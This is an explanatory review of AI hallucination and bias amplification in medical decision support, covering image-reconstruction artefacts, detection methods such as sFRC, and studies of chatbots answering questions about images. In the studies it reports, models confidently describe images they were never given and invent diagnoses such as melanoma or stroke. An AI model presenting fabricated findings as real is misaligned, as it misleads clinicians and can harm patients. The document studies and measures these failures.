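# AI hallucination and the amplification of biased or unorthodox practice in medical decision support

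## Clinical decision support and two ways it can mislead

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician findings, risk estimates, summaries or recommendations about a particular patient. Examples include drug-interaction alerts, programs that mark suspicious spots on mammograms, and chatbots that read a patient's notes and propose a treatment. Clinicians catch many of its errors because the output looks wrong, but two kinds are harder to notice. The first is hallucination, in which the software presents a finding, a fact or a piece of anatomy that neither the patient's data nor the medical evidence supports. In the second, the software picks up biased, outdated or eccentric practices from its training data, or from the clinician using it, and presents them as confident advice.

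### The systems and how they learn

The oldest systems follow rules that people wrote, such as one that triggers a warning whenever a doctor orders two drugs that interact. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (Challen, Denny and colleagues, 2019) describes these systems as predictable and usually effective at reducing error, mostly in prescribing, guideline adherence and simple risk scores. When a rule is wrong, someone can find it and change it. Written rules failed for diagnosis because the relevant information is too broad and varied to write down, so researchers turned to systems that learn.

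A classifier takes an image or a set of measurements and returns a category or a probability. It learns from examples that are each paired with an answer, called a label. During training, it might receive a chest X-ray and output a probability *p* of pneumonia. A formula then converts the gap between *p* and the label into a penalty, commonly −log *p* if the label is "pneumonia" and −log(1 − *p*) if it is not. For an X-ray labelled "pneumonia", the penalty is about 0.1 if the output is 0.9 and about 2.3 if the output is 0.1. An algorithm slightly adjusts the classifier's internal numbers to reduce the penalty, and the cycle repeats many thousands of times. Developers then measure accuracy on labelled X-rays that they kept out of training.

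The penalty depends only on the labels, so a classifier trained on radiologists' opinions learns to reproduce those opinions, including the mistakes. When developers cannot obtain the quantity they care about, they often substitute a recorded one (a proxy label), such as the cost of a patient's care instead of the need for it. A classifier can also depend on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is unrelated to the disease. Accuracy may then fall sharply under distribution shift, a difference between the training data and the data the system is used on. Challen and colleagues cite an eye-disease system that worked on scans from one machine but not another until its developers added a step to standardise the images.

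Image reconstruction software produces the picture itself. It typically learns from pairs of poor and good scans, and when a fast or low-dose scan lacks information, it fills the gap with patterns learned from other people's scans. In *Hallucinations in medical devices* (2025), Granstedt, Kc and three colleagues, all at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), point out that no processing can recover a diagnostic detail that the scanner did not measure.

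Developers train a large language model to predict the next piece of text and then tune it to answer questions and follow instructions. A vision-language model also accepts images. In the first stage, the "label" is the text that came next, so training rewards likely text. Likely text is often true, but Granstedt and colleagues stress that likelihood and truth are different. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment*, a review of AI in clinical chemistry, notes that a language model's answer can change with the prompt and the settings, whereas a classifier's possible outputs are fixed in advance.

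Singh, Bapna and colleagues (2025) reviewed 1,016 authorisations in *How AI is used in FDA-authorized medical devices* and found that quantitative image analysis was the most common use. These authorisations are a poor guide to what clinicians consult, partly because a 2016 law excludes some decision support from the definition of a medical device. The FDA explains how it currently interprets that exclusion in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Software that analyses medical images does not qualify, according to *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cooley. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) lists conditions for the exclusion, including that the software must let the clinician independently review the basis for a recommendation. This review works as a safeguard only if the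 software has not made up the basis it gives.

### False alarms and invented evidence

Most classifier errors involve no fabrication, and simple arithmetic shows how common they can be even in a good system. Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom a test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the disease.

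Take a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and 1,000 patients of whom 1%, or ten people, are ill. The test flags nine of the ten and misses one. It also flags 10% of the 990 healthy patients, which is 99 people. Of 108 alarms, nine are true, so the positive predictive value is about 8%. The same test looks far better where the disease is common:

| Patients who have the disease | True alarms per 1,000 | False alarms per 1,000 | Positive predictive value |
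|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 99 | 8% |
| 10% | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 90% |

The last row resembles many training sets because developers often rebalance their data, since classifiers learn best from roughly equal numbers of sick and healthy cases. Challen and colleagues warn that without a later correction, the system will over-diagnose the rare condition. Its probabilities will also be poorly calibrated, meaning they won't match observed frequencies. In a well-calibrated system, about 20% of the patients given a 20% risk turn out to be ill. Prevalence can also change after the system is released. Challen and colleagues cite a study of models for acute kidney injury in which false positives increased as the injury became less common.

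An ordinary false alarm leaves the evidence intact. If a program circles a blood vessel and calls it a nodule, the radiologist can look at the spot and see a vessel. The hospital can also estimate how often this will happen, and developers can adjust the program's alarm threshold to trade false alarms against missed cases.

Invented evidence is different because it corrupts what the clinician would check. A language model may write that a scan shows a 9 mm nodule when there is none, and a colleague who reads only the report cannot check it against the scan. Some models describe an image they never received, an error called a mirage. Reconstruction software can put a false structure in the scan itself. Granstedt and colleagues print a CT image in which an AI program has added two loops of bowel and some plaque-like features. The image looks like any other scan, and the additions are evident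 only when it is compared with a reference image made from complete measurements. Patients who have had a faster scan with incomplete measurements will usually have no such reference.

### What counts as a hallucination

The word "hallucination" was first used as praise. Pilgram, El Kababji and colleagues (2025), in *Magnitude and Impact of Hallucinations in Tabular Synthetic Health Data*, trace it to programs that sharpened low-resolution images, often of faces, by adding detail the input lacked. When people applied the word to language models, it came to mean a defect, but they did not agree on which one. *AI Hallucinations* (2024), a review of the term's use across several fields, found no formal and consistent definition.

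Definitions of hallucination differ in what they compare a model's output against. Factuality measures output against the world, and faithfulness measures it against the source the model was working from. If a patient smokes but the notes never mention it, a summary that calls the patient a smoker is factual but unfaithful. A related scheme separates intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, from extrinsic ones, which add to it. *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* (2026) describes that scheme as too coarse for medical images because it does not capture spatial relationships, anatomical constraints or the physics of the scanner.

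A wider disagreement is over what counts as a hallucination. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, count any misleading medical content a model generates, and emphasise errors that could affect clinical decisions. Their taxonomy includes outdated guidance and answers that reflect or amplify bias in the training data. Xia, Bayerlein and colleagues (2026), in *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging*, restrict the term to fabricated abnormalities or artefacts that look realistic. One of Kim and colleagues' examples of hallucination is a model that reports no liver abnormality despite a written report of a suspicious lesion. Xia and colleagues would call the erasure of a real lesion from a scan an "illusion" rather than a hallucination.

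Granstedt and colleagues instead define a hallucination as an error plausible enough to be mistaken for correct output, whether or not it does harm. The same error can therefore be a hallucination to a patient and an obvious mistake to a doctor. This reasoning is sound for a regulator, because a device that makes fewer errors can still be more dangerous if users believe the remaining ones. The definition also includes any convincing false alarm.

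The broad definitions of hallucination work for counting harm but are poorly suited to finding its causes, because they group an invented drug with an accurately repeated but outdated guideline, and these errors need very different fixes. A more useful definition of hallucination is output that presents a finding, fact or structure as real without support from the patient's data or the medical evidence. Under this definition, failing to report something that is present is an omission.

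### Why published rates do not compare

These choices greatly change the measured rate. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* (Allaf and Ozcan, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B on 100 orthodontic questions in May and June 2026. Of the 500 answers, 89.8% contained a hallucination when every unverified citation counted, 74.2% when only citations that a completed database search failed to find counted, and 13.0% when only content that could change a treatment decision counted. The models' individual rates ranged from 73% to 100% on the loosest count and from 10% to 16% on the strictest, where no difference between any two models remained significant after statistical correction. None of these figures estimates the rate in ordinary use, because 45 of the questions contained a planted falsehood, such as a bracket system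 that does not exist. The paper also uses its own severity tiers. But all three overall rates come from the same 500 answers, so the sevenfold gap is due entirely to the definition of hallucination.

The measured error rate also depends on whether a study counts claims or whole answers. *Comparative quality, readability, and factual reliability of four publicly accessible chatbot systems*, a study of heart failure education, scored whole responses, so an answer with one false statement counted the same as an answer with five. If a model gets 3% of individual claims wrong and the errors are independent, about 26% of its ten-claim answers will contain at least one error.

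Synthetic patient records are an extreme case. Pilgram and colleagues called a record hallucinated if it did not exist in the population being imitated, and found a median rate of 99.1% across seven types of generator. Prediction models trained on those records performed almost equally well regardless of the rate. In medical summarisation, *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* (Khoruzhaya, Varyukhina and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 30 studies in which reported rates ranged from 1.47% to 61.6%, depending on the task and the method of evaluation, so an average would not be meaningful.

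### The objection to the word

In psychiatry, a hallucination is a sensory experience without an external stimulus. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, object to using the term for language models, which have no sensory experience. They prefer "confabulation", which means producing false details without recognising them as false, though they concede that fewer people know the word. Hatem, Simmons and Thornton (2023), in *A Call to Address AI “Hallucinations”*, worry that the term could stigmatise people who do hallucinate, and propose "AI misinformation".

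"Confabulation" is also an awkward name for a class of errors. *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning*, a work on the theory of memory, argues that the same confabulatory process can yield a true statement. Xia and colleagues note that some AI researchers use the word more narrowly, for errors that are also arbitrary, changing from run to run on identical input. "Hallucination" remains the usual term, and it need not imply that a program perceives anything.

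### Amplification and unorthodox practice

The other failure, amplification, can occur even when every cited fact is correct. It means that a system's advice departs from good care further, or for more patients, than the practice or belief it came from. Suppose past doctors ordered a scan for 60% of one group of patients and 40% of another, though both were equally ill. A system that always recommends the most common past action will advise a scan for everyone in the first group and no one in the second, widening the gap from 20 percentage points to 100. A system can also amplify one surgeon's habit by learning it from that surgeon's records and making it the default for a whole hospital. A system that passes on a bias at its old strength still does harm, but it does not amplify the bias.

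Unorthodox practice is treatment that departs from accepted guidelines or from what most clinicians do. It is not necessarily wrong, because guidelines change, differ between countries, and are written for populations that exclude some patients. Experts also disagree. Allaf and Ozcan cite a comparison of chatbots in which the three orthodontists who served as the reference standard agreed only moderately with one another.

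A check that treats every departure from a guideline as an error can flag correct claims, as *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) shows. GPT-5.4 answered 160 cardiology questions from memory, and a second model, GPT-4.1-mini, compared each claim with four European guidelines. The researchers reviewed all 606 flagged claims by hand and found that only 284 were real hallucinations. The checker had misjudged another 235, which agreed with the guideline. Of the rest, 50 were correct according to another source and 37 followed a different version of the guideline. These last two groups, about one in seven of the flagged claims, departed from the chosen text but were not invented. Some of the 37 may still be bad advice, because an older version can be out of date. Deciding which ones are requires evidence about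 outcomes, which a comparison with one document cannot supply.

### An early list of the risks

Challen and colleagues set out much of this in 2019, in a framework of eleven risks sorted by how soon they expected each to matter. The near-term group contains distribution shift and three others: insensitivity to the consequences of an error, predictions that no one can inspect, and unsafe failure, where a system answers despite having too little information. To prevent unsafe failure, they recommended abstention, in which the system declines to predict either way. To illustrate sensitivity to consequences, they pointed to dermatologists who over-diagnose melanoma out of caution. This habit somewhat lowers a doctor's measured accuracy but protects patients, and a classifier tuned only for accuracy will not learn it.

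Three medium-term risks in the paper bear most directly on amplification. The first is reinforcement of outmoded practice. When a regulator withdraws a drug, a programmer can edit a hand-written rule, but a learning system has only records of the old treatment and none of its replacement. The second is self-fulfilling prediction. A system forecasts a poor outcome for certain cancer patients, so their doctors choose palliative over curative care, and the resulting deaths enter the data and appear to confirm the forecast. The third is automation complacency, the tendency to miss a system's errors when it has usually been reliable, especially when the user is juggling tasks at the end of a shift. The paper discusses it alongside automation bias, in which a clinician accepts the output and stops looking for contrary evidence.

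The long-term group concerns systems that act and keep learning on their own, such as an automated heparin infusion that gives a pulse of the drug just before each blood test to improve the result. Challen and colleagues called those risks theoretical in medicine at the time. For the other groups, they cited documented medical cases of distribution shift and an experimental literature on automation bias, but relied on hypothetical examples for outmoded practice and self-fulfilling prediction. The eleven risks do not include invented content. The systems they considered classified patients, scored risks or set doses, and did not write reports.

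## False structures in reconstructed and enhanced scans

Software computes CT and MRI images from the scanner's measurements. A CT scanner sends X-rays through the body from many angles and records how much all the tissue along each beam's path weakens it. An MRI scanner records radio signals that describe the image as a mixture of wave patterns, with coarse waves for broad areas of light and dark and fine waves for edges. When the scanner has taken a full set of measurements, long-established formulas reliably reconstruct the image.

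A full set of measurements takes time, and in CT it also exposes the patient to radiation. Haller et al. (2025), in *The current status of AI accelerated MRI techniques in clinical use*, list the benefits of faster MRI, including patient comfort, shorter waiting lists, fewer errors from movement and lower costs. But a faster scan often skips measurements, and then many different images fit the data equally well.

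### Many images from one measurement

Suppose an image has only two pixels and the scanner measures only their sum, which is 10. Any pair that adds up to 10 fits the measurement, including (5, 5) and (9, 1). A network trained mostly on uniform tissue will return something close to (5, 5), because its training images with a sum of 10 usually looked like that. If the patient has a bright spot, (9, 1), the network erases it. A network trained on scans full of bright spots can add a false bright spot to uniform tissue.

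The two images differ by (4, −4). Those numbers sum to zero, so the change has no effect on what the scanner records. Mathematicians call the set of all such changes the null space, which here contains every pair (*t*, −*t*). More generally, if a matrix *H* converts an image *x* into measurements *Hx*, the null space contains every change *n* for which *Hn* = 0. Measuring the left pixel separately would determine both pixels in this example, but a real MRI scan that skips two-thirds of its measurements leaves tens of thousands of independent changes undetected.

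The training penalty affects which image the network produces. A penalty on squared error pushes the network towards the average of the training images that fit the scan data. If 90% of those were (5, 5) and 10% were (9, 1), the average is (5.4, 4.6), and a real bright spot almost disappears. To avoid this blurring, developers often add a second network, trained to distinguish artificial images from real ones, and penalise the first network when the second succeeds. This arrangement, called a generative adversarial network (GAN), produces crisper images, but it rewards realism, and a false blood vessel can look as realistic as a true one.

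### Mapping the invisible errors

Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues (2020), in *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction*, used the null space to distinguish errors caused by a program's assumptions about images from other errors. They split every image into a part that the scanner can measure and a part that it cannot, which lies in the null space. If a scanner measures only the sum of two pixels, the image (9, 1) splits into (5, 5), which has the same sum, and (4, −4), which is invisible to the scanner. If the patient's true image is (5, 5) and the program returns (9, 1), the invisible part is wrong by (4, −4). A null-space hallucination map shows these errors pixel by pixel.

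Another map shows errors in the measurable part of the image. If the program returned (8, 4), its sum of 12 would contradict the recorded 10, and this map would show an error of (1, 1). Software can correct such errors by checking its image against the measurements. The null-space map requires the true image, so researchers can make one only in tests. Scanners also measure some patterns too weakly to distinguish them from noise, and the full definition groups those patterns with the null space.

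The null-space map does not show omissions. A simple formula that sets the invisible part to zero returns (5, 5) for every sum of 10. It misses every bright spot, but its map stays blank because the formula has added nothing.

Bhadra and colleagues tested the maps on simulated MRI scans with a third of the usual measurements. They trained a U-Net, a common type of image-processing network, on 2,500 brain images from adults. They tested it on 69 adult images and on 69 images from a study of children with epilepsy, which were made on different scanners. They compared it with two methods that don't learn from other patients' scans. Total variation assumes that images consist of smooth areas with few edges, and deep image prior fits an untrained network to each scan.

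The researchers located the areas where each method's map showed large, coherent errors and scored the image there by structural similarity, where 1 is a perfect match to the true image. The U-Net's median score was 0.84 on adults and 0.75 on children. Total variation scored 0.71 and 0.73, and deep image prior scored 0.73 and 0.76. The U-Net's training gave it a clear advantage on familiar scans, which it lost under distribution shift. It also added distinct false structures to a child's scan that the other two methods did not. The adult and child scans differed in both patient age and scanner, so the experiment cannot show which mattered more.

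The maps also helped to identify causes. One false structure appeared in the images from all three methods. An ordinary map of total error showed it clearly, but the hallucination maps did not, because simulated noise in the measurements had caused it.

### When false detail is unavoidable

*On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) shows what missing measurements imply for any reconstruction program, with or without AI. An inverse problem is the task of working back from measurements to what produced them.

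Their results begin with the set of all realistic images that could have produced a given measurement, allowing for noise. The diameter of this set is the largest difference between any two of its images. Suppose (5, 5) and (9, 1) are the only realistic images whose pixels sum to 10. Each pixel differs by 4, so the differences add up to a diameter of 8. A program that returns either image will be wrong by 8 for patients whose true image is the other one. Returning (7, 3) would reduce the error to 4 for everyone, but that image is unrealistic. No program can bring its worst error below half the diameter.

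The main theorems apply to programs whose images look realistic and agree with the measurements to within the noise. Such a program can add only false details that the scanner can barely detect, meaning that they change the measurements by no more than twice the noise level. A false detail also cannot be larger than the diameter. But if the program returns a single image and the diameter is above zero, it will add or remove detail for at least one possible patient, with an error that can approach half the diameter.

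The key condition is that the program would have reproduced the detail accurately if it had been there. In the two-pixel case, a program that correctly returns (9, 1) for a patient with a bright spot must also return (9, 1) for a patient with uniform tissue, because it receives the same measurement, 10, from both. Reducing the risk requires more measurements, less noise, or reliable knowledge that rules out some of the images. A program can also avoid the problem by returning several images that fit the measurements, though a radiologist then has to interpret them all.

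These theorems establish that some possible patient will receive a false image, but not how often this happens, and such a patient may be very rare. The diameter is also difficult to calculate, because a finite collection of scans contains only some of the possible images. Iagaru and colleagues searched more than 16,500 brain slices at eightfold acceleration, in which the scanner takes about an eighth of the measurements. Even the closest pair's measurements differed by more than noise could explain.

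The researchers built pairs of brain scans by hand that would give the same measurements in an accelerated scanner. They took a detail from one scan, kept only the part of it that the scanner could not measure, and blended that part into another scan. This let them add and remove blood vessels, replace a ventricle (a fluid-filled space in the brain) and insert a cyst of the pineal gland. The altered scans looked realistic, but a U-Net reconstructed them as if nothing had changed, so it would have left out the cyst if a patient really had it.

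The measurements captured much of a larger mass, however, and the part they missed looked quite unlike the mass itself. A program whose output fit the measurements therefore could not have added that mass to a scan without one. The danger is greatest for small or faint details, although "faint" here depends on what the scanner samples and may not match what a radiologist finds hard to see.

### Early evidence

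False structures appeared in medical images well before this theory. *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation* (Cohen, Luck and Honari, 2018) describes an early demonstration in image translation, in which a program converts one type of scan into another. The researchers trained programs to make their output resemble a chosen set of brain scans. The programs could add tumours to healthy brains when that set contained too many patients with tumours, and could remove real tumours when it contained too many healthy people. The researchers skewed the training sets deliberately, so the experiment shows how these errors can arise but does not estimate how often they occur in practice.

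In the 2020 fastMRI challenge, organisers gave teams incomplete MRI measurements and compared the images the teams reconstructed with images made from complete measurements. The organisers reported that some entries that used deep learning showed brain structures the patients did not have. Iagaru and colleagues note that these entries included some of the highest-ranked.

### A commercial system in use

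Such software is now a routine product. Siemens Healthineers sells Deep Resolve Boost, a network that converts raw MRI measurements into images, and reports a 70% gain in speed for brain imaging on its *Deep Resolve* page. *Deep Resolve Boost in 2D MRI for Neuroradiology* (Hakim, Rohner and colleagues, 2026) compared accelerated scans made with the software against standard ones. An MRI examination consists of several sequences, each a series of images that brings out different features of the tissue. The study reported results for each sequence separately.

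In results quoted by Iagaru and colleagues, 94.5% of the accelerated sequences had good or fair image quality, and 95.7% were at least as good as the standard ones. But 84.8% contained new artefacts, commonly in the brainstem and the grey matter deep in the brain, and artefacts were more pronounced in 27.3%. The accelerated scans also showed the outlines of the hippocampus, brainstem and cerebellum less clearly. In two patients, new marks in the temporal lobes could have been mistaken for disease. Other sequences from the same examinations, including high-resolution 3D images, showed no lesions there.

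Iagaru and colleagues present these figures as evidence that hallucinations are not rare in MRI. However, the 84.8% counts all artefacts, including streaks and distortions that nobody would mistake for anatomy, so it is not a rate of invented lesions. The compared scans also differed in both scan time and software, so the comparison cannot show how much the network contributed. Some of the artefacts may be known ones that stood out more once noise was removed, which Siemens Healthineers warns users can happen.

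The same advice describes a loss of detail that is harder to see. A scan that takes a quarter of the full time has less than half the signal-to-noise ratio of a full scan. With an older reconstruction method, the extra noise gathers in visible clouds, so a radiologist can tell that the area is unreliable. Deep Resolve removes the clouds, but Siemens Healthineers says that detail may be lost to blurring in the same places, and the radiologist no longer has the clouds to show that the area is unreliable.

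*Deep Learning-Based Image Quality Enhancement Combining Denoising and Super-Resolution* compared breast MRI scans reconstructed from the same raw data with and without Deep Resolve Boost and a companion sharpening program, to isolate the software's effect. The software reduced noise and made contrast look much better to readers, but measured contrast barely increased. The study attributes the apparent gain to crisper boundaries and less noise. A reader's impression of quality is therefore weak evidence of how much a scan reveals.

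### Finding false structures with a reference image

Common quality scores have a similar weakness because they average over the whole image, so a small false structure hardly affects them. Kc, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration*, developed a local test at the FDA. The name stands for scanning Fourier ring correlation. It compares an AI-processed image with a reference image of the same patient, made from complete measurements, as follows:

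1. Cut both images into matching square patches. For the main CT test, each patch was 64 pixels wide.
2. Convert each patch into its wave patterns with a Fourier transform, and group the waves into rings, from coarse to fine.
3. For each ring *q*, calculate how well the two patches agree:

   FRC(*q*) = Σ *F*₁ · *F*₂\* / √(Σ |*F*₁|² × Σ |*F*₂|²)

*F*₁ and *F*₂ are the transformed patches, the asterisk marks the complex conjugate, and each sum covers the points in ring *q*. An agreement value of 1 means the patterns match, and a value near 0 means they are unrelated. The method then finds the ring at which agreement first drops to a preset level, which was 0.5 for CT and 0.75 for MRI. It flags the patch if the drop comes at or below a chosen fineness, called the hallucination threshold.

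The threshold matters because coarse waves almost always agree and the finest ones, which are mostly noise, almost never do. False structures in these images appeared at scales in between. To set the threshold for CT, the researchers marked plaque-like spots, indentations and distorted shapes that were known errors in five images. They settled on 0.33 cycles per millimetre, a pattern that repeats about every 3 mm.

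For the main experiment, they shrank CT images by a factor of four and had a GAN restore them. They had trained the GAN, called SRGAN, on smooth-looking images from six patients. They tested it on 188 images from another patient, each in a familiar smooth version and an unfamiliar sharp version. Of 12,032 patches in each version, sFRC flagged 451 in the smooth images and 787 in the sharp ones. The researchers also tested a more advanced GAN, SR-WGAN, and bicubic interpolation, which enlarges an image by a fixed formula. In the table, PSNR is a standard score based on pixel-by-pixel error. Higher scores are better for both PSNR and structural similarity.

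| Method | Test images | PSNR (decibels) | Structural similarity | Patches flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicubic | Smooth | 33.85 | 0.904 | 36.8% |
| SRGAN | Smooth | 36.74 | 0.945 | 3.7% |
| SR-WGAN | Smooth | 39.93 | 0.970 | 4.2% |
| Bicubic | Sharp | 32.86 | 0.818 | 39.0% |
| SRGAN | Sharp | 33.72 | 0.860 | 6.5% |
| SR-WGAN | Sharp | 36.05 | 0.878 | 7.5% |

SR-WGAN scored better than SRGAN on both standard measures, but sFRC flagged it more often. Kc and colleagues could not tell whether SR-WGAN made more errors or triggered more false alarms, because they had tuned the threshold on SRGAN's output. sFRC also flagged more than a third of the patches produced by bicubic interpolation, a fixed formula that blurs heavily but cannot add anatomy learned from other patients. The test therefore detects lost detail as well as invented detail, so its rates are not rates of hallucination in the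 narrower sense of invented detail.

Some of the errors could matter to a patient. In one image, SRGAN darkened an area of fat until it looked like air. Radiologists look for even small amounts of air where it should not be, so this error could mislead them.

On MRI, Kc and colleagues tuned sFRC to agree with the hallucination maps of Bhadra and colleagues and applied it to 196 patches from four brain images. In images reconstructed with the standard formula, it flagged two patches when the scan was complete, 22 when half the measurements were missing and 60 when two-thirds were missing. A U-Net reduced the 60 to 43, and total variation reduced it to 42. Neither method made up for the missing data, since both counts were still higher than the 22 flagged with the standard formula and half the measurements.

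The number of areas sFRC flags also depends on its settings. Kc and colleagues tested a recent CT program that combines AI with a model of the scanner's physics, giving it only 36 X-ray views. At a threshold of 0.33, sFRC flagged nothing. At 0.50, with smaller patches, it flagged several areas, and a medical officer who checked them against the reference confirmed false dark bands and abnormal-looking bowel. A count of zero therefore means only that sFRC found no mismatch at the chosen level of detail.

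The method also misses errors at settings that otherwise work well. In one CT slice, it missed several false structures and flagged the same regions only in neighbouring slices. In an MRI image, it missed damage to the fornices, a pair of nerve tracts deep in the brain. Experts did not check all 787 flagged CT patches, so the number of real errors among them is unknown. The CT evidence is also narrow, because all 188 test images and the five used for tuning came from one patient.

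The biggest practical limit of sFRC is that it needs a reference image, so it can be used only for patients who have had complete scans. For everyone else, the pasting procedure of Iagaru and colleagues offers a partial check. A radiologist who doubts that a small cyst is real could replace it with normal tissue from another scan, keeping only the part of the change that the scanner cannot measure. If the cyst disappears and the image still looks realistic, the radiologist cannot tell from the data whether the cyst was real. If the cyst remains or the image no longer looks realistic, the measurements support the presence of the cyst.

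This check works on one detail at a time and requires an accurate linear model of the scanner. Kc and colleagues point out that even developers may lack the information to build that model. Another sequence or a slower scan is often more practical because it supplies new measurements.

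## Findings reported from images that do not show them

Software can report a false finding from a good-quality scan if it relies on something other than signs of the disease. Classifiers had this fault long before chatbots accepted images. It is harder to notice in a vision-language model, which also writes a convincing description of what the image supposedly shows.

### Shortcuts in classifiers

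In *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026) recall earlier classifiers that relied on the hospital of origin or on skin markings instead of signs of disease. Zech and colleagues (2018) trained classifiers to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from hospitals with very different rates of the disease. The X-rays also carried traces of their source, so a classifier could improve its score by recognising the hospital. Accuracy often fell on X-rays from a hospital outside the training data.

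DeGrave and colleagues (2021) found a similar fault in classifiers for COVID-19. The training sets took X-rays of infected patients from one source and most other X-rays from another, so any difference between the sources helped to predict the label. In dermatology, surgeons mark the skin around suspicious moles with ink, and Winkler and colleagues (2019) showed that these markings raised a classifier's melanoma scores for harmless moles. Rulers in an image pose the same risk, because doctors tend to measure suspicious moles.

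An ordinary test can miss a shortcut. Suppose hospitals A and B each supply 1,000 X-rays, and pneumonia is present in 400 of A's but only 20 of B's. A classifier that answers "pneumonia" for every X-ray from A, and never for B, catches 400 of the 420 cases, a sensitivity of 95%. It also correctly rules out pneumonia in 980 of the 1,580 cases without it, a specificity of 62%. New X-rays from the same two hospitals would give much the same result, because they contain the same clue. Testing each hospital separately would expose the fault, because the classifier gives the same answer for every X-ray from a given hospital.

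Developers also look for shortcuts with heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that most affected the output. A bright patch over a ruler, or over lettering in the corner of an X-ray, is good evidence of a shortcut. There is weaker evidence that the classifier has recognised pneumonia when the patch is over the lung, because the map shows the location but not what the classifier detected there. Heat maps also cannot isolate a clue that covers the whole image, such as one hospital's typical contrast. Changing the image and checking whether the answer changes is a more direct test.

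### Descriptions without an image

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, released March 2026) tested AI models with questions about images they were not given. The test, Phantom-0, has 200 questions, ten in each of 20 categories, including chest X-rays, birds and satellite views. The researchers sent each question as text and did not mention that the image was missing. GPT-5 then judged the answers, counting an answer as a mirage if it neither acknowledged the missing image nor expressed any uncertainty.

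The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. Gemini 3 Pro diagnosed an acute stroke and named the artery involved. When asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. When the researchers added a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence, the rate rose to between 90% and 100% for most models. The companies' chat apps detected the missing image more often, but their mirage rate rose again when they were told there was one attachment.

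To see which diseases a model invents, the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis 200 times for each of five kinds of medical image. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common results, but diseases outnumbered them in total. Frequent answers included melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs emergency treatment. These results suggest a lean towards serious disease, but they come from one model and a prompt that falsely said an image was attached.

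*Hearsay* (Vohra, July 2026) used similar prompts on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Most of the prompts also gave the patient's age, sex and race, and the models had to answer on a form with a separate field for the diagnosis. Overall, the models invented a diagnosis in 18% of cases, according to *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data* (Sapio, 2026).

Gemini almost always left the diagnosis blank, while GPT-5.4 invented diagnoses for every combination of patient and image type. Claude usually refused, but it diagnosed melanoma in 94 of 100 runs when a 65-year-old white man asked about a "skin mole". When Vohra changed "skin mole" to "skin lesion", Claude refused all 100 times. Melanoma is more common in older white men, but that cannot justify diagnosing it without an image.

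In 62 of the 94 melanoma answers, Claude's explanation acknowledged that the image was missing, even though the diagnosis field named a disease. A clinician who read the explanation would be warned, but a program that copied only the diagnosis field would add the invented disease to the patient's record without that warning.

### High scores without images

Asadi and colleagues also removed the images from six benchmarks and gave the questions to Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. The models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy on average. The researchers then trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark. On held-out questions, it beat all the leading vision-language models, and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

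In *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, the AI critic Gary Marcus took the text-only model's top score on ReXVQA as a sign that something is "deeply wrong". The score demonstrates a fault in the benchmark. The model could not look at an X-ray, so many of the questions must be answerable from their text alone. That does not establish that a model with access to an X-ray ignores it.

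Guessing also accounts for part of the 70–80%. One of the six benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consisted of yes-or-no questions, so random guessing would get about half of them right. A model that scored 80% with images would keep 62.5% of that accuracy by guessing. By the study's own counts, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 37.9% of the questions on another benchmark, MedXpertQA-MM, without images and 77.8% with them. Images therefore added 39.9 percentage points, which does not fit the paper's statement that every model's accuracy without images exceeded what the images added.

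Asadi and colleagues argue that accuracy on an ordinary benchmark cannot show whether a model read the image or inferred the answer. The model's written reasoning cannot show this either, because a mirage produces the same kind of explanation. Some of their readers have made a broader claim, but they write, "We do not claim that models never use images". Asadi also told Live Science, in *AI 'mirages' mean tools used to analyze medical scans could fabricate their findings*, that the models are "very good at interpreting images".

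They propose an image-removal test, called B-Clean, that works as follows:

1. Ask each model every question without its image. Keep the wording the same and do not mention the removal.
2. Record the questions that each model answers correctly.
3. Delete every question that at least one model answered correctly.
4. As an optional extra, train a text-only model on the deleted questions and any public training questions, then delete whatever it can answer.
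5. Ask the remaining questions with their images and compare the models' scores.

It is important not to tell the model that the image has been removed. When the researchers told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell in most categories. Telling the model would therefore leave some questions in the test that it can answer from text alone.

The researchers applied the test to three models, without the optional step. The table gives each model's accuracy with images before and after the deletions.

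| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (general) | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medical) | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |

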